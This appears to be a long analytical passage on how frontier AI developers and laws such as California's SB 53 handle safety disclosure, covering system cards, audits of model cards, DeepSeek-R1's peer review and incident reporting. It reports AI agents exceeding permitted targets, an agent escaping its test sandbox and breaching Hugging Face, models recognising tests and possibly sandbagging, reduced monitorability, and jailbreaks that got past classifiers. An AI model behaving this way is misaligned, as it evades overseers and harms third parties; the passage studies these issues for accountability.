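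Another approach is to check what users submit. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a method that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, developed to screen the inputs to protein design tools. A developer that runs such a tool on its own servers can screen every request, but someone who has downloaded an open model can run it without the screening.

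## What do frontier model reports say about safety?

Frontier developers write much more about safety than most of the biologists and security researchers in the last section, but in such long reports readers can miss the difference between finding a danger and doing something about it. A developer that finds its model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus has measured a risk. If it then adds a filter that blocks such questions, it can describe a mitigation. It has tested that mitigation only when people have tried to get past the filter and it knows how often they succeeded.

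### Dangerous-capability evaluations

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the system card Anthropic published in November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic first reports whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then covers harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and the model's own conduct, including its honesty and any attempts to escape from a test environment.

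In one exercise, participants used the model on a difficult research task, and graders scored their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another concerned rare earth metals. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas.

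Few conference papers describe a risk in this much detail. However, the 15 days are the graders' estimate and the 27 participants gave opinions, so a comparison with teams working without the model would be stronger evidence.

It is also unclear what result would have changed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second threshold for biology. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how high the scores would have had to be. He rejected a similar decision about AI research, because the non-profit evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Without a threshold stated in numbers, readers can compare scores from one model to the next but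 can't show that a decision broke the policy.

OpenAI uses a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in that family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Developers also differ in what they emphasise. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models. Google's report on Gemini 3 had sections on training data, sustainability and severe risks, while xAI's report on Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual use. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by several outside organisations. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 were the most detailed and included studies of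 the model's internal workings.

### Safeguards against misuse

Frontier developers describe their safeguards more concretely than most conference papers do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are still one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise announced that it would first offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers, then to more people working on cyber defence.

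These mitigations are real, but that doesn't mean they are strong enough. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but this is a judgement that readers need test results to assess.

Some of the best safeguard tests have come from governments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The testers got past the classifiers, for instance by writing requests in cipher, and found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

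Outsiders found specific faults and the developers responded to them, which is better evidence of change than anything in the studies of impact statements and checklists. But the outsiders found the faults by testing the safeguards, and all of this could have happened even if neither company had published a card.

### Tests of the model's own conduct

A model working as an agent can cause harm even when its user does not intend any. For example, it may use a password without permission or hide a failure. Developers therefore test whether models misbehave when given the chance.

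OpenAI built one safety test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The 48% is a measured risk, and reporting it was candid. The improvement is evidence about this kind of failure, but weaker evidence about others, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong and had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. Astra may still fail in ways that this training did not address.

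A broader test gave a less dramatic result. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags may mean that the model behaved better or that the monitor caught less. OpenAI states in the system card that Astra's "monitorability", or how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, had decreased.

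Forkast, a news site, reports that the decline in monitorability concerned the model's written reasoning, and that misbehaviour had become easier to detect from its actions alone. The halved flag rate is therefore more convincing for misbehaviour that shows up in actions, such as deleting a file, than for plans the model never carries out. OpenAI could easily have left out the drop in monitorability, but because it published that too, readers can see why the flag rate needs careful interpretation.

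### Outside testers

Both companies now include evaluations by outside groups. The Mythos 5.2 card has a section on METR's assessment of the model's capabilities and another on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also tested Astra, according to Forkast. In simulated environments, Astra attacked software supply chains by creating fake identities and slipping malicious code into shared projects.

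Outsiders can also examine a developer's defences. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work requires the developer's permission, so the developer still decides which systems outsiders can see and for how long.

### Open-weight models

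People who download an open-weight model can train it further, as with Evo 2. This fine-tuning can often undo the model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that most safety training comes undone within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, running them might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025, but it couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

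Casper and colleagues looked for reports of safeguards that still matter after release. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released new models in 2025, then read the technical reports and model cards for each one's most popular model family of that year.

| Safeguard | Model families that reported it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 |
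| Testing what happens after hostile modification | 1 |
| Training the model to resist modification | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Marking or tracing copies of the model | 0 |

The six disclosures about training data are less impressive than they look. Alibaba's Qwen3 report and Google's Gemma 3 report each had one to three sentences on the subject. Some others described data used in later safety training, which protects a model less against modification than excluding dangerous material from the start. Only IBM's report devoted a whole section to the subject. The DeepSeek-R1 report mentioned none of the five safeguards.

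Only OpenAI reported hostile testing. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and published the results in a separate paper. According to Casper and colleagues, this research also found that one method of filtering the training data had not worked. This is one of the most useful disclosures in the sample, because anyone relying on that method can now learn that it did not work.

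Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and that their table is not a scorecard. They also left out separate filtering programs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because users can switch them off. Still, fine-tuning is an obvious way to misuse an open model, and nine of the ten developers reported nothing about how well their models would resist it.

### Why counting safety sections overstates disclosure

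A much larger audit had more favorable results. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, and only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

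The first two figures show that developers include safety sections, but not what they write in them. Chae and colleagues found that these sections often contained general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer tested, what went wrong or which kinds of attack defeated the model's safeguards. Such a warning doesn't help a hospital choose a model. A more useful card might report that the model gave a dangerous drug dose in 12 of 400 test questions, and more often when the user claimed to be a doctor. A count of safety sections would not distinguish this card from one that contains only a general warning.

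A keyword match also doesn't show that a developer tested its model for a danger. Chae and colleagues found terms related to information security in 288 cards and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. It would be surprising if more than half of these developers had assessed their models for help with weapons of mass destruction. Some may have mentioned the subject only in a standard disclaimer, and some matches may come from words with innocent uses, such as "chemical" in the name of a science test.

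The total also gives some companies a lot of weight, because it counts every version of a model separately. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, and their cards tended to contain fewer safety keywords than Meta's or Google's. If one company added a safety paragraph to its template, the overall percentage could jump without anybody running a new test. The cards of the most-downloaded models contained no more safety keywords than the rest. Users evidently don't avoid poorly documented models, so developers have little commercial reason to write better cards.

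Mamirov and colleagues labelled each subject in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and performance, usually in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model, so a simple search for headings would miss many sections.

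The same researchers then scored 50 models automatically. A program searched the web for documents on each subject, and three language models voted on how complete the documents were. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour lost the most points, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model).

This method costs less than $3 for all 50 models, but it reveals little about mitigation. Safety evaluations account for 25% of the score and critical risks, such as cyberattacks, for another 20%. Risk mitigation accounts for only 4%, so a developer could describe every danger thoroughly, mitigate none of them and still score 96%.

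### Effects on society

Bias, privacy and the environment get less attention in frontier reports than weapons and hacking. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored coverage of seven subjects from 0 to 3, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little context, and 3 for an account detailed enough to interpret.

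Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. The gap is probably real, but the comparison favors outsiders. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. They scored developers on all seven subjects, with a zero for each one left out. The 2.64 therefore seems to measure how well outsiders report the tests they run, while the 0.77 also reflects tests that developers didn't report. The quarterly averages imply a lower developer score, about 0.56, for reports published at release, so the 0.77 probably includes results that developers published later.

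The scores of six developers for their release reports show how uneven the coverage is:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
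| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Anthropic's ranking shows how much an audit's results depend on what it measures. The company was among the leaders in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, which gives heavy weight to severe risks and tests of conduct. Reuel and colleagues gave no credit for tests of biological or cyber risk, but they did include the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, which only about 15 of the 186 reports mentioned.

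In the quarterly figures, the average score for environmental reporting fell sharply, from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for bias fell less, from about 0.9 to 0.6, and recovered somewhat in the last quarter. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, so new developers with sparse reports cannot fully explain the lower averages. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias tests for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one.

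In interviews, ten people involved in developing models or setting policy for them explained some of the reasons for what companies do and don't report. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" on the environment. Another described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the best-covered subject, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputation. These are only a few people's views, but they fit the pattern of reporting. Developers once published energy figures, so the difficulty of measuring energy use can't be the only reason they stopped.

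The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators on topics from training data to how their models are used, also shows a decline. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the drop may reflect harder questions and a different sample. A company can write at length about refusals and jailbreaks but disclose little about its data, which may be why xAI scored only 14 despite being near the top of the *AI Transparency Atlas*.

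### Late and missing reports

Some developers have let customers use a model before publishing a report on its risks, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

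The leading companies were more punctual in 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised that its card would appear at launch, and Mowshowitz published a long commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card two days after that model came out. But developers can still leave gaps when they choose which models need a card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the Pro version.

A card that appears on time may also need correcting, as Anthropic's account of the BenchCAD test did. Two days after the date on its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a public changelog. There it explained, among other things, that the earlier text had described the initial version of a safeguard. A public changelog is better than replacing the file without comment because anyone who relied on the first version can see what changed.

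### The developer chooses the tests

Developers choose which tests to publish and which settings to use for them. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest setting, to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its purpose, but together they don't show how reliably the model refuses harmful requests when it reasons for longest and is most capable.

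Differences in testing methods also make it hard to compare companies. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies on testing language models and found no common safety protocol that developers apply consistently. For example, companies allow attackers different numbers of attempts. Suppose a jailbreak works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. A developer that allows one attempt will report a 1% success rate, while one that allows 100 will report about 63% for the same filter. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that a system card is good evidence of how a company says it tests its models, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

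Developers also choose which uses to discuss. Their staff may use a model for research before the public gets access, and Charnock and colleagues argue that cards should cover this internal use too. They want companies to disclose how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. Some of these details could help competitors or attackers, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders.

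More disclosure of this kind would be valuable because internal models can have access to the code and data used to build their successors. A filter that blocks the public's questions about viruses wouldn't prevent an internal agent from inserting a flaw into the next model's training.

### When the model suspects a test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts the same way in the test as in real use. That assumption is getting weaker because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

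Anthropic also measured test awareness, using tools that read the model's internal states. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

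These percentages measure different things. A model may consider that it might be being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic would score such a transcript 5 or less, so some awareness was probably present in more than 43% of transcripts. A writer on the forum LessWrong, cheema, found the card's wording confusing even on this point.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic said little about whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic wants its models to act the same way whether or not they suspect a test, so this is the result that readers most need. OpenAI also acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra that test awareness limits what its alignment results show.

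The effect on a published result could be small or very large. Suppose a developer finds misbehaviour in 1% of its tests, and the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 43% of the tests, it misbehaved in about 1.8% of the others, but if it suspects 96%, that rate rises to 25%. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

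Awareness of being tested could also make a risk look larger than it is. A model that takes a scenario to be fictional may do something in it that it would refuse to do to a real person. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model could deliberately give poor answers to seem harmless, and the developer would then underestimate what it can do.

Developers could estimate how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour by running the same task in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from real work, and reporting the difference. They could also use the tools that detect test awareness to suppress it, then check whether the model behaves worse. Either result would be more useful to readers than another percentage of transcripts in which the model noticed the test.

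## Did journals and laws obtain more than voluntary reporting?

A developer that writes its own system card can leave out any test it likes. A journal has more leverage because it can refuse to publish a paper until the authors answer the referees. Since January 2026, California has also been able to fine the largest AI developers for false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What peer review added to the DeepSeek-R1 paper

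The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1 with a preprint in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* that September, so readers can compare the two accounts. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek submitted the paper on 14 February, and eight referees examined it, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025).

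The DeepSeek-R1 preprint mentioned harmlessness as one aim of the training but had no separate safety evaluation. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has an ethics and safety statement and a long safety report in the supplement. In the statement, the team warns that someone could use a jailbreak to get workable plans for making explosives, or fine-tune the public model to remove its protections.

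Scientific American reports that DeepSeek's team responded to the referees by describing the model in less human terms and adding details about its training data and safety. Some of the safety results date from April 2025, two months after the paper was submitted. The referees therefore probably prompted new measurements as well as changes to the text, which conference reviewers rarely do when they raise an ethical concern.

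For the main safety test, the team wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as violence, discrimination and privacy. It then combined questions like these with 2,232 jailbreak templates, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9% | 12% |
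| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 11% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without a filter | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 9% | 4% |

In the main text, Guo and colleagues call R1's safety "moderate" and comparable with that of GPT-4o. This fits the results for ordinary questions, but the main text omits the most worrying result in the paper, which is that with a jailbreak R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because the GPT-4o figures include the effect of any filters that OpenAI applies. But Qwen2.5, which anyone can also download, did far better than R1.

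DeepSeek's filter searches each conversation for suspicious keywords and sends any matches to a second model for review. It reduced unsafe answers mostly through refusals, and R1 refused 87% of the jailbreak questions with the filter on. However, the filter runs only on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download R1 get the model without it. DeepSeek published the second model's instructions and advised companies that offer R1 to build a similar filter. This helps companies that want a filter but does not stop malicious users from running R1 without one.

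By the time *Nature* published these figures, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Outside researchers had also found the weakness much earlier. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported on 2 February 2025 that they had got past R1's safeguards every time. Peer review added the developer's own confirmation that R1 was easy to jailbreak, and a comparison with rival models on the same tests.

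### What the referees could not settle

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a later critique of the study, found the safety evaluation thorough but objected that all its tests were static. DeepSeek's team used a fixed set of templates, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. This matters more for the filtered model, which failed 4% of the time, because an attacker who learned which keywords trigger the filter could avoid them, and the failure rate might then rise a lot. It matters little for the unfiltered model, which already failed 86% of the time.

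The safety report also contains no test of the second danger in the ethics statement, that others could fine-tune R1 to remove its protections. OpenAI did test this with gpt-oss. The missing test is probably the bigger gap for an open model, since nobody can filter what people do with R1 on their own computers.

The same critic objected that the main text gives almost no detail about the training data except that it came from the internet. The 83-page supplement gives amounts of mathematics and code, but not exactly where the material came from or whether DeepSeek had the right to use it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also gave the company a zero for disclosing how it acquired its data.

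Referees asked about the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. The team replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure, but he found the reply plausible because other laboratories had reproduced the method without OpenAI's data. The referees had to rely on indirect evidence like this because they had no access to the full training data.

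*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies with DeepSeek's paper. The journal made this automatic only for papers submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025), so DeepSeek presumably chose to allow it. Outsiders can therefore see which claims the referees questioned, whereas system cards include nothing comparable.

The journal's editors praised DeepSeek in an editorial titled "Bring us your LLMs" (large language models), but they can only invite developers to submit. A company that expects awkward questions can publish a report on its own website instead, and a seven-month review is too slow for a model that its developer may replace within the year. Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose a lot, but this happened after the release and only because DeepSeek had volunteered for review.

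### What California has required since January 2026

Compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is mandatory for developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The law firm ZwillGen and the security company ObjectSecurity have summarised the main duties. A large developer must:

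- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models and oversees these decisions, and review it every year
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, for which a system card is enough
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
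- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework

Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Leading models cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train, so a single penalty would be a minor expense.

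Most of these duties concern documents that the leading companies were already publishing. The internal assessments add more, because public system cards often contain little about how a company uses a model before release. But companies submit these assessments to the state, not the public.

SB 53 also made frameworks legally enforceable. If a company promises that outside experts will test any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it could now be fined for breaking that promise, whereas in 2025 it would have faced criticism. If the company promises only "appropriate testing", however, a violation will be very hard to show. The law sets no minimum for the tests or safeguards, so a developer with a strict framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework.

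California's law is also narrow in scope. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below the law's computing-power threshold. DeepSeek, whose open model gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak questions, would therefore not have had to report anything to California.

Some of these limits resulted from bargaining. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that legislators dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Winshell also reports, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects when they report a danger.

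The loss of those protections is serious because enforcement depends so much on tips. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to learn of violations from journalists, employees who come forward or its attorney general's own suspicions. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough."

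### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken California's new AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

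When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. OpenAI also judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

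OpenAI may be right about what it meant when it wrote the framework, but it published the clarification with the model that needed it. A framework restrains a company very little if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

The Midas Project, an outside group, could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework with fairly specific commitments. The group found a mismatch by comparing the framework with the system card, which is how disclosure is supposed to work, and it didn't need access to the model.

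The next step is up to the state attorney general, whose office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public penalty seems to have followed. Without a ruling, nobody knows whether a developer may rely on its own reading of an unclear promise, and other companies have little reason to write clearer promises.

### An incident outside the law

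In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of an AI agent during a security test. According to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general, the company had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The agent exploited a software vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems in a breach that lasted for days.

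Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover this event, which seems to be the kind a law on frontier AI should bring to light. The law defines critical safety incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody physically can fall outside the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. He had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

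SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report the break-in, so officials had to ask for information. Fifteen states joined the demand, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI later described a new safety test based on the incident.

If the narrow definition were widened to include every time an agent left its test environment, the state's emergency office might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook a serious one. But a successful attack on another company is easy to distinguish from a trivial fault. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is injured.

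### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

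The fines can be much larger than California's. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

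| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| What officials receive | Assessments of internal use and reports of incidents | Framework, model reports and reports of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

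Confidential reports to the EU's AI Office can include details that would be unsafe to publish, but outsiders can't check them. For example, a developer can tell the Office exactly how someone got past a filter for questions about biological weapons, while a disclosure published in California may redact this. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework was public. Researchers can't audit the European reports as they have audited checklists and model cards, so the public has to trust the AI Office to read them critically.

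Other US states have followed California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. There is still no federal law of this kind.

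### Did developers report more after January 2026?

Before these laws, governments relied on promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House they would report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

The promises may have affected what companies published, since the leading developers did write frameworks and system cards. But developers decided for themselves when a promise applied. Google, xAI and OpenAI had each made at least one of the promises, yet in 2025 each released a model with a late system card or no card at all, and none was penalized.

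The leading companies published their model cards more promptly in 2026. SB 53 may be the reason, because it requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The companies may also have been responding to the criticism they received in 2025, or to customers who were more worried about powerful models. There are too few developers and releases to separate these explanations using the timing of the cards.

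A better test would compare developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't. If cards from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic improved after January 2026 while those from developers below the threshold stayed the same, the law would be a likely cause. The audit of ten open-weight model families from 2025 found that only one developer reported testing its model after hostile modification. That audit could be part of the baseline, but someone would have to repeat it on models from 2026 and include closed models.

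Even a well-designed comparison would miss part of the effect. The assessments of internal use are confidential, and the state won't publish summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027. These summaries will be anonymous and combine reports from several companies, so readers won't be able to use them to check a particular developer's card.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 prompted corrections to system cards. The possibility of a fine for false statements gives developers a good reason to correct errors publicly, as Anthropic did in 2026, but the law covers only statements about catastrophic risks and how companies manage them. One of Anthropic's errors concerned BenchCAD, a test of ability, so it was probably not a violation, and Anthropic may have corrected it for other reasons. The law's narrow scope also means it gives companies no reason to report more on bias, privacy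 or the environment, where reporting has declined.

The most detailed review of the law's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published in November. It is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it doesn't settle how well companies have complied. Singer and colleagues recommend that California develop better ways to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both recommendations suggest that checking still lags behind disclosure. Some of the people who worked on the review have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, which has inside knowledge of the system but isn't neutral.

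### Is a duty to disclose enough?

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that regulators know too little to set technical standards. Singer and colleagues say lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. A duty to disclose produces evidence in the meantime. AEI similarly argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, a jailbreak test made compulsory in 2023 would probably have required attacks that no longer worked by 2026.

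Critics reply that such laws mostly codify what companies were already doing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Brookings, a think tank that views the law more favourably, also sees it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. A company could truthfully disclose that its model fails most jailbreak tests and still release it, as DeepSeek in effect did.

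Both sides have a point, and which is more convincing depends on what one expects companies to disclose without a legal duty. SB 53 changes little for a developer that already publishes careful reports, except the penalty for lying. It is a real improvement for developers that would prefer to publish nothing, provided the state enforces it. The late and missing cards of 2025 show that even companies with published safety policies sometimes preferred not to publish.

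Fast-changing technology is a reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but lawmakers could still require outside experts to examine a developer's claims without prescribing how. They could also require a developer to state in advance which result would stop a release. Under such rules, outsiders could have challenged Anthropic's decision on the biology threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2.

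California attorney general Rob Bonta, who is responsible for enforcing SB 53, evidently wants more than disclosure. In December 2026, he and a state senator proposed a bill with stronger safeguards and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

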